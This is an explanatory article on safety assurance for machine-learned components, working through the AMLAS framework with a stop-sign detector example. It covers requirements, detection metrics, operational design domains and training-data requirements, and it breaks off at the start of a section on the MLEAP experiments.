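# Safety assurance of machine-learned components: evidence about the training data, the training procedure and the trained model

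## The learned component and the safety case

Safety assurance is the work of showing, before a system goes into service, that its risk is acceptable. Engineers have long done this for the software in aircraft, trains, cars and medical devices, largely by comparing what the software does with a written specification. A machine-learned component is a bounded part of a system whose behaviour comes from one or more trained models, together with the data processing they need to run. It makes that comparison harder because an optimisation program, rather than a person, produces its rules for turning inputs into outputs, using examples. Developers use such components mostly for tasks where ordinary programming has failed, especially interpreting camera images, and in a car or an aircraft an error in that task can kill people.

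Approval therefore has to rest instead on evidence about the training data, the training procedure and the trained model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through one case in detail, a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. The case is easy to follow but still hard enough to show where the problems arise.

### How examples become a fixed function

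The detector takes in one frame from a video camera, which is more than six million numbers at high-definition resolution. It outputs a list of rectangles, each with a name such as "stop sign". To build it by supervised learning, people first collect frames and label each one with the correct rectangles and names. This gives a set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is a frame and y is its label. Developers assume that some unknown function f produced the labels, and they look for a function h that approximates f.

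They start by choosing a family of candidates. For a neural network this means an architecture: layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, often millions of them. Write w for all the weights together and h_w for the function they define. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how far an output lies from its label, and training lowers the average of that number over the examples:

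L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The optimiser is the program that lowers L. In its simplest form, it computes the slope of L with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L (w ← w − η∇L(w), where the developers set the step size η), and repeats this many thousands of times. Training then stops, and in offline supervised learning, the only form considered here, the weights stay fixed in service. The trained model is therefore a fixed function, but training involves chance, and a second run from different random starting weights generally produces a different model.

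A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence of good performance on the road, because a function that merely stored the training frames with their labels would score perfectly and be useless there. The quantity that matters is the expected loss on frames the car will meet later, and nobody can write down the distribution those frames come from. Good performance on unseen inputs is called generalisation, and *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) treats it as the central difficulty in verifying a model. Developers estimate it by measuring errors on examples they have held back from training. The estimate is less reliable the less those examples resemble real driving, and it loses its value if they influenced the training.

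The word "validation" regularly causes confusion between machine-learning developers and software engineers. Ashmore and colleagues note that machine-learning developers use it for the frequent checks they run on a model while they are still tuning it. Software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs.

### The trace from requirement to code

For conventional software, the evidence for approval depends on a chain of documents. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe this chain under DO-178C, the governing standard in aviation. Engineers start with high-level requirements, divide the software into parts, and refine the requirements into low-level ones, each concrete enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They then write the code and test at each level. Traces connect the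 requirements, code and tests. A trace can be as simple as a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement it implements.

Suppose a low-level requirement states that the braking software shall apply full pressure when it receives an emergency signal. A reviewer can find and read the ten lines of code that do this, then find the test that exercises them. Reviewers can also trace code back to requirements. Code that traces to no requirement may be unnecessary or may do something nobody asked for, and a requirement with no corresponding code has probably been forgotten. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have executed, and ask the same questions about any code that was not executed.

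The requirement that the car shall detect every stop sign ahead of it should next be broken down into low-level requirements, but it is hard to write more than the first few. A stop sign looks like a red octagon with white letters, unless it has faded, a branch hides half of it, or low sun behind it makes it look black. Aravantinos and Diehl think this difficulty is to be expected. If engineers could break the task into such pieces, they could program the pieces by hand, and they use a neural network precisely because they could not. On this view, the difficulty comes from the task and would remain with a different kind of learned model.

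The code does not help either, because it consists of generic instructions to multiply and add, which would be much the same in a cat detector. The weights make the program a stop-sign detector. A single weight, say the four-millionth, with a value of −0.0131, has no requirement of its own. It contributes a little to a great many outputs, and a reviewer cannot tell by looking at it whether it is necessary, superfluous or harmful. Coverage fails as well, because every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100 per cent (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics maker, called the traceability objectives "irrelevant" for learned models.

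SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a gap analysis of how and why the existing standards cannot be relied on for AI software. The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarise the gap as three differences from conventional engineering. Machine learning starts from data rather than from knowledge set out in requirements and models. A trained model is not directly understandable, whereas conventional designs are made by people for other people to read and audit. Unlike source code, the low-level design that a machine produces does not trace to functional requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the statement, including that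 gaps in the training data can lead to unintended behaviour that the usual verification is poorly suited to find. The same committee is preparing a new standard to fill the gap, and ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) gave its planned publication date as the end of 2026.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose to repair the chain by replacing the low-level requirements with the data set, the architecture and the training settings, since together these are what the software needs to generate the model. They would then trace each example to a described part of the operating environment ("roundabout", "one-way street"), and each version of the network to its predecessor, with a measurement to show that it is better. They concede that a developer could cheat by handing in only the last version and calling it the first. An anonymous reviewer of the paper, which a safety conference rejected in 2019, made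 the deeper objection that tracing requirements to data gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil them. This seems right, because even a perfect set of traces into the data would not show what the optimiser produced from it.

### Claims, evidence and what joins them

Aravantinos and Diehl also remark that a trace was never a full justification. Engineers would like to argue that a given piece of code exists because of a given requirement, but they seldom write that argument out, and a trace is an easy substitute for it. Where traces no longer work, someone has to write out the argument.

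A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adopt this common definition in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Many regulations and standards require safety cases, in industries that include nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. The argument consists of claims, each supported by further claims or by evidence. The context specifies what the claims are about, for instance which roads and which weather. Assumptions are statements that the argument uses without supporting them. If the stated context or an assumption turns out to be false, the argument no longer holds, even if the test results are good.

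Many industries draw these arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols joined by arrows. It calls a claim a "goal" and an item of evidence a "solution", and it has further symbols for contexts, assumptions, justifications and strategies, a strategy being the stated way of splitting one claim into several. A small case for the stop-sign detector, adapted from the pattern that Paterson and colleagues give, needs three claims:

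- Claim 1: the detector satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in its stated environment. The context is a description of the car, its camera and the British roads it will use. The argument assumes that the hazard analysis for the whole car has identified those requirements correctly. The strategy is to argue separately about development and deployment.
- Claim 2, which supports claim 1: the trained model meets its requirements. The evidence is its results on images that the developers never had.
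- Claim 3, which also supports claim 1: the model still meets them on the car's own computer. The evidence is a repeat of the tests on that hardware.

Claim 3 matters because the small computers in vehicles often need a converted model with its weights stored at lower precision, and the conversion can reduce accuracy.

A critic can use the layout to see which points to challenge. The evidence under claim 2 is a number, and it supports the claim only if the test images resemble British roads and the developers had no access to them. An argument for why the case can rely on an item like this is called a confidence argument. The notation doesn't check the evidence, so a well-drawn case can still rest on a bad set of images, and someone has to inspect the images to find out.

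### Data, procedure and model

Evidence about the training data shows what the optimiser could have learned. For example, if the collection contains hardly any frames taken in heavy rain, counting the frames by weather reveals the gap. A test of the model may well miss it if the test images came from the same collection, and the training log would look normal. In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, such a count reveals a shortage of heavy rain, and the developers fill it with synthetic images. Data evidence cannot show which of the many functions that fit the examples the optimiser found. If nearly every red object at a junction in the collection is a stop sign, the rule "any red object at a junction is a stop sign" fits the data nearly as well as the intended rule.

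Evidence about the training procedure shows how the developers produced this particular model. In the same worked example, they save effort by starting from the weights of a network used in an autonomous truck. Part of what the detector does may then come from truck data that are not in the car's data set. The development log records this origin, which a test score does not show. The log also records how many candidates the developers trained before they kept one. This matters because the best of two hundred scores on the same test images will tend to overstate how well the chosen model performs. A model with an exemplary log can still perform poorly.

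Evidence about the trained model shows what it does on the inputs examined. Only this evidence can reveal an actual failure, such as a level of fog beyond which the detector starts to miss signs. But testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With 256 brightness levels for each value, the number of possible high-definition frames has about fifteen million digits. Formal verification is proof that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a precise specification for every input in a stated set. It can cover sets too large to test one by one, though so far these have mostly been small regions around known examples. The safety argument therefore also needs evidence that the inputs examined represent those the detector will meet on the road, which is again evidence about data.

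One regulator has accepted a similar division in practice. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace sought approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and training procedure, and test results for the trained model. The company and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. The precedent is modest because the network only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, and its failure would have minor consequences. There is also still disagreement about how much weight each kind of evidence should carry. The FAA has complained that the draft aviation standard focuses too much on the development process at the expense of the deployed product.

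### The six stages of AMLAS

A safety case needs an argument as well as test reports and data sheets. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a research report for the FAA, argue that analysing a model in isolation is insufficient, and that a safety argument has to connect the model's accuracy, robustness and data to the hazards of the whole aircraft. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the framework followed here, is a method for building that connection. A group at the University of York published it as guidance in 2021 and in a journal version in 2025. It grew out of a survey by Ashmore and colleagues, who divided a learned model's lifecycle into data management, learning, verification and deployment. AMLAS adds two stages before these so that the work starts from hazards.

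| Stage | Work | Claim to support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the component, the system and the environment; allocate safety requirements to the component | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Restate those requirements so that a model can be measured against them | The restated requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones |
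| 3. Data | Set requirements for the data; collect and check the data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, log the decisions, select one | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Check the selected model independently, by test and where possible by proof | The model satisfies each restated requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Move the model to its target hardware, test it there, monitor it in use | The allocated requirements remain satisfied in the deployed system |

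Stages 3, 4 and 5 produce the evidence about the data, the training procedure and the model, respectively. Stage 3 produces three separate datasets: development data for building the model, internal test data the developers use to choose between candidate models, and verification data withheld from the developers for the independent check in stage 5. AMLAS supplies an argument pattern for every stage, written in the Goal Structuring Notation, with blanks for the component's details. The stages do not have to run in strict order. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, the team may have to return to stage 3 to collect more foggy images, or to an earlier stage to reconsider the requirement.

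AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, so it does not catch errors in the hazard analysis. Evidence for the method is still limited. Paterson and colleagues point to applications in a treatment adviser for sepsis, an emergency braking system for pedestrians and a wildfire alert system. These show that people can build a safety case this way, but not that the resulting cases are right more often than others. The York group describes its evaluation as still under way. It also lists as open questions how to define precise metrics for the requirements and how to justify the data requirements from a safety point of view.

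The method focuses on offline supervised learning. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that parts of it, chiefly those on requirements and data, may also benefit other kinds of learning, such as reinforcement learning, and the sepsis adviser is an example. The journal version adds that the method is meant for traditional components such as image classifiers rather than generative models such as large language models. It therefore clearly covers a stop-sign detector with frozen weights, but not a car that takes its driving decisions from a large language model.

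## Turning a hazard into requirements a model can be tested against

The first two stages of AMLAS turn a danger on the road into measurable requirements that a model can be tested against. Engineers start from a system safety requirement, written to control a hazard of the whole car, and allocate a share of it to the component without reference to any particular technology. They then restate that share in measurable form, as what AMLAS calls the ML safety requirements. Finally, they validate these by checking that a model that meets them would also meet the requirement allocated to the component. A mistake in any of these steps carries through to the data, the training and the tests, because all three are designed around the ML safety requirements.

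### From the hazard to the component's share

A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed and hit crossing traffic. Braking for a sign that isn't there is also dangerous, because the car behind may hit the braking car or swerve out to overtake. Misjudging a sign's position could cause a crash too, if a car on the main carriageway of a motorway stops for a sign that applies only to vehicles taking the exit. Car makers find such dangers through a hazard analysis and risk assessment. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes combining this with the analysis of security threats, so that engineers derive safety goals and security goals from one description of the system. These goals overlap for a sign detector, since rust or a vandal's sticker may cause it to miss a stop sign.

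The system requirement is that the car obeys stop signs, and someone has to decide how many misses are tolerable. Paterson and colleagues suggest setting a limit on misses per 1,000 miles and dividing it by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance. For example, with invented figures, if the car may miss one sign in 100,000 miles and meets 50 signs per 1,000 miles, it will meet 5,000 signs in those 100,000 miles, so it may miss at most 1 in 5,000.

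How much of this the detector must achieve depends on the rest of the car. Hawkins and colleagues note that redundancy from a conventional component, which here could be a map of known stop signs, can reduce what is required of the learned one. Changing how the car uses the detector's output can also reduce it. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians. The car hit a child in every baseline run. They then let it brake gently once the detector's confidence reached 30 per cent, and fully above 85 per cent. With the same trained model, collisions with children fell to 2 in 25 runs.

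The car also needs to recognise the sign early enough to stop without harsh braking, and this distance depends on its top speed and on its brakes in bad conditions. From these considerations Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements for the detector:

- It shall detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
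- The probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists shall be below 1 per cent in each frame.
- It shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They describe the considerations but omit the calculation that a real safety case would have to show, so a reader cannot check why the first figure is 95 per cent and not 90 or 99.

### The detection metrics

Testers compare the detector's rectangles with the labelled ones. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

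IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Testers choose a minimum, often 0.5. A detection that reaches this minimum against a labelled sign is a true positive (TP), and any other detection is a false positive (FP). A labelled sign with no matching detection is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

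Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. The detector attaches a confidence score to each detection, and the car ignores any below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole trade-off as the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

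AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all object classes, so for stop signs alone the two are the same. Some versions also average over IoU minimums from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives a lower number for the same detector.

AMLAS calls for at least two kinds of ML safety requirement. A performance requirement sets how well the model must do its task, and a robustness requirement sets the range of conditions over which it must keep doing so. For performance, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. They choose this metric because it combines recall, precision and localisation, which correspond to the three requirements on the component. For robustness, they require the model to meet the same threshold over a set range of weather, light and damage. Neither requirement states the minimum IoU, so two testers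 could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

### Checking the translation

Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false reports, and misses the rest at every threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 beyond that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90 and it passes. Yet it misses signs in 10 per cent of frames, twice what the component requirement allows.

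Raising the limit to 0.95 would help a little, because it would guarantee that some threshold gives at least 95 per cent recall. Precision can't exceed 1, so average precision can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. But the car runs at one threshold, and average precision summarises performance across all of them, so a detector with an excellent score can still miss too many signs if the developers set its threshold too high.

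Average precision is an even worse check on the limit on false reports. On a test set where half the frames contain one stop sign and half contain none, a detector might find 95 per cent of the signs and report a false one in 5 per cent of the empty frames, five times the permitted rate. Its precision is 0.95, and if its false reports are spread across the confidence scores in the same way as its true ones, its average precision is 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90, so it passes again. Precision depends on how common signs are in the images, so on a real road, where perhaps one frame in a hundred contains a stop sign, the same detector's precision would drop to about 16 per cent.

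Position is the hardest of the three to translate, since IoU compares boxes in an image and the requirement is in metres. For a sign 75 centimetres wide, a box of the right size that is 25 centimetres too far to one side has an IoU of only 0.5, so the metric is stricter than necessary about sideways errors. But if the car judges distance from the apparent size of the sign, a box 2 per cent too small in each dimension puts a sign at 80 metres about 1.6 metres too far away, which is outside the limit even though the IoU is 0.96. Paterson and colleagues propose to justify their threshold by showing that any box that fails the threshold also violates the distance requirement. As worded, this is the converse of what safety needs, which is that any box that violates the distance requirement also fails the threshold.

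The metric also gives every error the same weight. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less harmful than reading it as 70. In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) add that a missed speed-limit sign matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one. Missing the stop sign once at 75 metres has almost no effect, but missing it repeatedly at 35 metres may kill someone.

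Bennaceur and colleagues found that improving their pedestrian detector's score did not remove the danger. They replaced the detector with a larger version, which raised mean average precision from 0.47 to 0.55, but the simulated car still broke its braking requirement when pedestrians stepped out at short distance. They attribute this to slower processing, 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. That explanation looks doubtful, as a car at 30 mph travels about two centimetres in the extra time, but the car failed the requirement whatever the cause.

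Developers can close most of these gaps by replacing the single score with separate figures for recall, the rate of false reports and the position error, all at the threshold the car will use. The worked example may not do this because, according to the survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins, neither AMLAS nor its companion method for whole autonomous systems gives detailed guidance on writing or judging ML safety requirements.

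### What a rate per frame hides

Even if the translation were correct, the 95 per cent figure would not show whether the missed frames were spread across all signs or concentrated on a few. At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, and a camera taking 30 frames a second records about 179 frames of the sign. A detector would score about 95 per cent if it missed 9 frames of every sign, but also if it detected nineteen signs in every frame and missed the twentieth completely.

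Scattered misses are harmless here because the car, braking at 3 metres per second squared, needs 30 metres to stop, which leaves about 110 frames in which to detect the sign. A detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame will let the car drive through the junction without stopping, and probably through the same junction every day.

Misses cluster because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a fixed network gives nearly the same answer to each. If misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row at a 5 per cent miss rate would be about one in ten trillion, and the requirement would be far too strict.

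The same applies to false reports. A camera at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 frames an hour, so a 1 per cent rate allows up to about 1,080 false frames. A system can easily filter out isolated ones by waiting for confirmation in later frames. But the same rate would also allow the model to mistake eighteen advertising boards an hour for stop signs, each for two seconds.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a rate per frame from a safety target, and also where such a derivation is fragile. The system in question warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least 6, so it fails when 7 or more are misses. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability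 p, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

This reaches the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124, so Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. An earlier study of the same system allowed 0.19, but it used a different probability distribution and required only 5 detections.

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements and that engineers must verify the component without it. This is fair as long as they also verify the original target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly. A detector that misses the same tenth of signs in all 12 images meets the limit of 0.1 per image but exceeds the safety target by a factor of 500. The derivation also leaves out false positives, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

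A requirement can instead limit how long an error lasts. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* for a camera used to keep a car in its lane on a US highway. The probability that the car leaves its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive the requirement that the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. Their template for component requirements has slots for the number of inputs over which the limit applies, the context, the metric, the probability of failure and the confidence in the claim.

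The later steps in the derivation are weaker and contain errors of the kind that validation is meant to catch. Allowing for errors that persist from frame to frame, they calculate that the model needs an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then adopt 0.889, an error rate four times as high, arguing that other parts of the system and offline validation results make up the difference. They give no calculation to support this, and they still derive their limits on recall (above 0.910) and precision (above 0.995) from the stricter figure. They also restate the 0.66-metre limit as a limit on mean squared error, which is measured in square metres. A model with a mean squared error of 0.6 would seem to pass, though its typical error would be 0.77 metres.

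The equivalent requirement for the stop sign would be set per sign. For example, it could require the car to confirm all but 1 in 5,000 signs before it reaches its braking point, with a limit on consecutive misses inside that distance. Developers can still use the rate per frame as a convenient target.

### Validation by review and by simulation

AMLAS lists two common ways to validate ML safety requirements. One is expert review, in which experts on driving and experts on the model check whether the restated requirements preserve the intent of the original ones. Reviewers could find the 90 per cent detector described above by hand in a few minutes, provided one of them knows how average precision works and another remembers where the 95 per cent came from.

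Engineers can simulate a system that meets the requirements before they have a trained model. For example, they can feed a simulated car correct detections, delete 5 per cent of them, and count how often it fails to stop. The result depends on which 5 per cent they delete. If they drop frames at random, the car will stop every time and the requirement will seem more than strict enough, but if they delete every detection of one stop sign in twenty, the car will run all of those signs. The simulation has to include the worst pattern of errors that the requirement permits, because nobody knows at this stage which pattern the model will produce.

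### Who sets the acceptable rate

All of this takes the tolerable number of missed signs as given. Hawkins and colleagues say it can come from the performance of an existing system, existing standards, or the views of experts, users and other stakeholders. For the stop sign, Paterson and colleagues suggest comparison with a careful and competent human driver.

The comparison is appealing because people already share the road with such drivers and accept the risk they bring, so they would not have to accept more risk from a car that does no worse. It also spares the developers from putting a value on a life.

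A requirement that the car miss stop signs no more often than a careful driver is hard to turn into a number. Nobody has a good count of how often careful drivers miss them, since most misses lead to no crash and leave no record, and crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers. Drivers also don't process the road as separate video frames, so the comparison can set a limit for the whole car but can't directly determine the detector's share of it. Equal rates may not mean equal danger either. A driver who overlooks the sign may still notice the line on the road or the traffic crossing ahead, and two drivers seldom overlook the same sign for the same reason, whereas every car in a fleet running one model can fail at the same faded sign.

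Hawkins and colleagues observe that society has so far left an accountable person to interpret vague standards such as "careful" at the moment of decision. With a learned component, someone must interpret them at the design stage and express them as a figure. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts and developers to do this together, with experts or regulation setting the acceptable level of risk. Leaving the figure to the developers alone seems unwise, because they can see which value their current model would pass.

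### Conditions that nobody listed

A rate also needs a range of conditions over which it applies. The operational design domain is the stated set of places, weather, speeds and users for which the system is meant to work. For the detector, Paterson and colleagues pick out six features of it that they expect to affect the model:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
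| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

The robustness requirement is that mean average precision stays at 0.90 or above over these ranges. This could apply to the test set as a whole, to each row, or to each of the 1,728 combinations. If it applies only to the whole test set, a detector can score 0.90 even if a tenth of the signs are in dark images and it finds none of them. Words such as "high" and "severe" also need to be defined by a measurement, such as visibility in metres, before two people could sort the same images in the same way.

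The table has no rows for snow, a dirty lens or the hand-held stop boards that road workers use. These are easy to add, but nobody can show that the list would then be complete, and Paterson and colleagues describe the completeness of the operational design domain as a subject of ongoing research. Concepts such as "pedestrian" are part of the problem. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the view that "pedestrian" cannot be fully specified, and Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people mean by such a word and any explicit requirement for it.

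The relevant conditions also depend on the model. In their simulations, Bennaceur and colleagues varied the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction, as well as the weather. The detector consistently missed children, and in at least one case the car braked late for an adult in bright clothing, which an engineer listing hazards from experience would probably have expected to make the adult easier to see. The finer differences may be due to chance, since there were only 15 runs for each clothing configuration and 5 per type of pedestrian in fog. Still, a team could not have listed all of these conditions before it had a model to test. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore treat the description of the domain as something to revise after each failure, and they do not claim that their search finds every kind of failure.

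Their method permits three responses to a failure: change the system, refine the requirement, or redraw the domain. Redrawing the domain is sometimes right, and they treat extreme fog as a sign that the developers had not stated the domain's limits. But the detector also missed every child in the moderate fog they tested, and they count that as a real failure. Redrawing the domain is also the easiest response, so a team under pressure could define its failures out of scope one by one. A narrower domain protects people only if the car can detect when it is outside the new limits.

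Requirements also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 specialists, most from companies that build perception systems for cars. They report that accuracy thresholds and acceptable margins of uncertainty often lag behind the models, so after some rounds of retraining the written requirements no longer describe what the system does. One engineering manager said that the Euro NCAP safety tests used to be common to all markets but increasingly vary by country. The interviews record engineers' perceptions, largely in Swedish industry, and cannot show how common the problem is.

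## Evidence about the training data

Once the requirements are settled, developers collect training examples. Ashmore and colleagues observe that these examples encode the requirements the model is meant to embody. Under AMLAS, the team therefore writes separate requirements for the data and argues for two claims. The first is that data meeting these requirements would make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements. The second is that the data the team collected meet the data requirements. A team can check its data diligently and still fail to establish the first claim if its data requirements leave out something the model needed.

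### Examples as a specification

A written requirement specifies the correct output for every case it describes. For example, "Detect any stop sign with at least half its face visible" applies to a sign that is 30 per cent hidden, even if no one has photographed one. A labelled example specifies the correct output for only one frame, so many functions can fit all the examples and still give different outputs on every other frame.

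Suppose a sign detector's training images show signs that are fully visible, 10 per cent hidden and 50 per cent hidden. These images do not establish how the detector will handle a sign that is 30 or 70 per cent hidden. It will probably handle the 30 per cent case, because networks usually work well between the conditions they were trained on, but there is only weak reason to expect this at 70 per cent, which is outside the range of the training images.

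Examples also encode unintended rules, such as treating any red object at a junction as a stop sign, and no one can find these rules by reading the data. Contradictions are also hard to spot, because an optimiser given conflicting labels for similar images produces a compromise without flagging the conflict, whereas a reviewer may notice that two written requirements conflict.

Paterson and colleagues judge data by four properties and give the stop-sign detector five data requirements, DR1 to DR5:

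| Property | Meaning | Requirements for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data resemble what the component will meet in its own system and environment | DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera. DR2: all road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads |
| Completeness | The data include the conditions named in the robustness requirement | DR5: there are samples of each viable combination of the six condition features |
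| Accuracy | Errors from collection, processing and labelling stay within set limits | DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it |
| Balance | Each class has enough samples | DR4: there are equally many samples of each sign in the Highway Code |

### German images for British roads

In the worked example, the images come from Germany and were taken with a different camera. The team addresses DR1 by noting that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution. But cameras with the same resolution can differ in colour, lens distortion and performance in low sun, and the phrase "sufficiently representative" doesn't limit any of these differences. The team could check the effect directly with little effort by mounting both cameras on one car, driving past some known stop signs, and comparing the detector's recall on the two recordings.

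For DR2, the team removes images containing signs that British roads don't have. This is reasonable because the stop sign is the same red octagon in both countries. But the remaining images still show German roads, where people drive on the right and most signs appear on the right of the frame. A network that has learned this pattern may do worse in Britain, where most signs are on the left. Developers often mirror images to add variety, which would move these signs to the left but also reverse the letters on the stop signs.

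Removing images also can't fill gaps in the dataset. DR4 requires as many images of the British "give way" sign as of any other sign, but German roads can't provide any, because the British triangle has words on it and the German one is blank. As worded, DR2 would accept a dataset with no images of British streets. DR2 should cover the surroundings as well as the signs, and a few thousand labelled British frames would show how much the difference between the two countries matters.

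### Counting combinations

*Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of MLEAP, a two-year research project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), repeats the agency's definition of a complete data set as one that sufficiently covers the entire space of the operational design domain. DR5 makes this definition concrete by listing combinations of features. The six features allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

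If the team collects 100 images of each combination of conditions, it needs 172,800 images for one class of sign and 8.64 million for fifty classes. Each of the 100 images should come from a separate encounter with a sign, because consecutive frames of the same sign add little to the first.

Some of these combinations are very rare. Suppose that one encounter in 100 happens in heavy rain and one in 4 in the dark, that one sign in 50 is half hidden, and one in 100 is severely damaged. If these conditions are independent, all four occur together once in two million encounters. At 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the team would have to drive four billion miles to collect 100 such cases.

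DR5 requires only "viable" combinations. That is fair if it excludes impossible ones, such as glare from a low sun in the middle of the night, but a team in a hurry may come to treat "viable" as "easy to find". The worked example does not say who decides which combinations are viable. Its evidence is also too weak to show that DR5 is met. The team counts images separately by level of rain, fog, glare and so on, and reports that too few have heavy rain. These counts don't show which combinations are covered, since a collection might have 10,000 frames in heavy rain and 10,000 in the dark, but none in both.

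Pairwise coverage, a common compromise borrowed from ordinary software testing, requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one combination. Rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and each combination can include only one of them, so the team needs at least 16 combinations. With known designs, 25 are enough. At 100 images per combination, the team needs between 1,600 and 2,500 images instead of 172,800.

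Pairwise coverage can miss conditions that are harmful only in combinations of three or more. The six features have 847 possible triples of values. Each combination contains 20, so 16 combinations cover at most 320, or 38 per cent. A pairwise set might include a half-hidden sign in fog by day, a half-hidden sign on a clear night, and a fully visible sign in fog at night, but no half-hidden sign in fog at night. Paterson and colleagues name nearly this case, fog with an obscured sign in low light, as one that is known to be hard. Pairwise coverage works in ordinary software when one or two factors are enough to trigger most faults, but there is no good reason to assume that this is true of a neural network. It seems sensible as a minimum, with experts adding the larger combinations that worry them.

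### Synthetic rain

The team has good reasons to fill the shortage of heavy-rain images with synthetic ones. Ashmore and colleagues recommend adding artificial samples where real ones would be too costly, slow or dangerous to collect, and the bounding box around a sign stays correct when a program draws rain over the image.

Rain streaks drawn by a program on images of dry scenes leave out much of what heavy rain does to a camera image. In real heavy rain, the road reflects headlights, lorries throw up spray, drops on the lens blur parts of the picture, and the camera lengthens its exposure because the sky is dark. A network trained on drawn streaks may learn to handle only the streaks. If the test images come from the same program, the network will score well and the problem will go unnoticed. The number of images can also mislead, because 10,000 rainy images made from 500 dry frames still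 show only 500 scenes.

AMLAS requires the team to consider the gap between its samples and the real environment. The team can measure this gap by collecting some real frames in heavy rain, keeping them out of training, and comparing two detectors on them, one trained with the synthetic images and one without. If the synthetic images don't improve recall in real rain, they only serve to meet the quota in DR5. Paterson and colleagues also allow altered images in the verification data where real ones can't be found. Passing on those images supports a claim only about the rain that the program generates, so the team has to argue separately in the safety case that real rain is no harder for the detector.

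### The MLEAP experiments

The agency's guidance defines representativeness as similarity between the distribution of the data's key characteristics and that of the real inputs. Representativeness conflicts with completeness, because a model needs extra examples of a rare condition to learn it, and those examples distort the distribution. The MLEAP researchers, from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, tried many methods for measuring both properties on aviation data.

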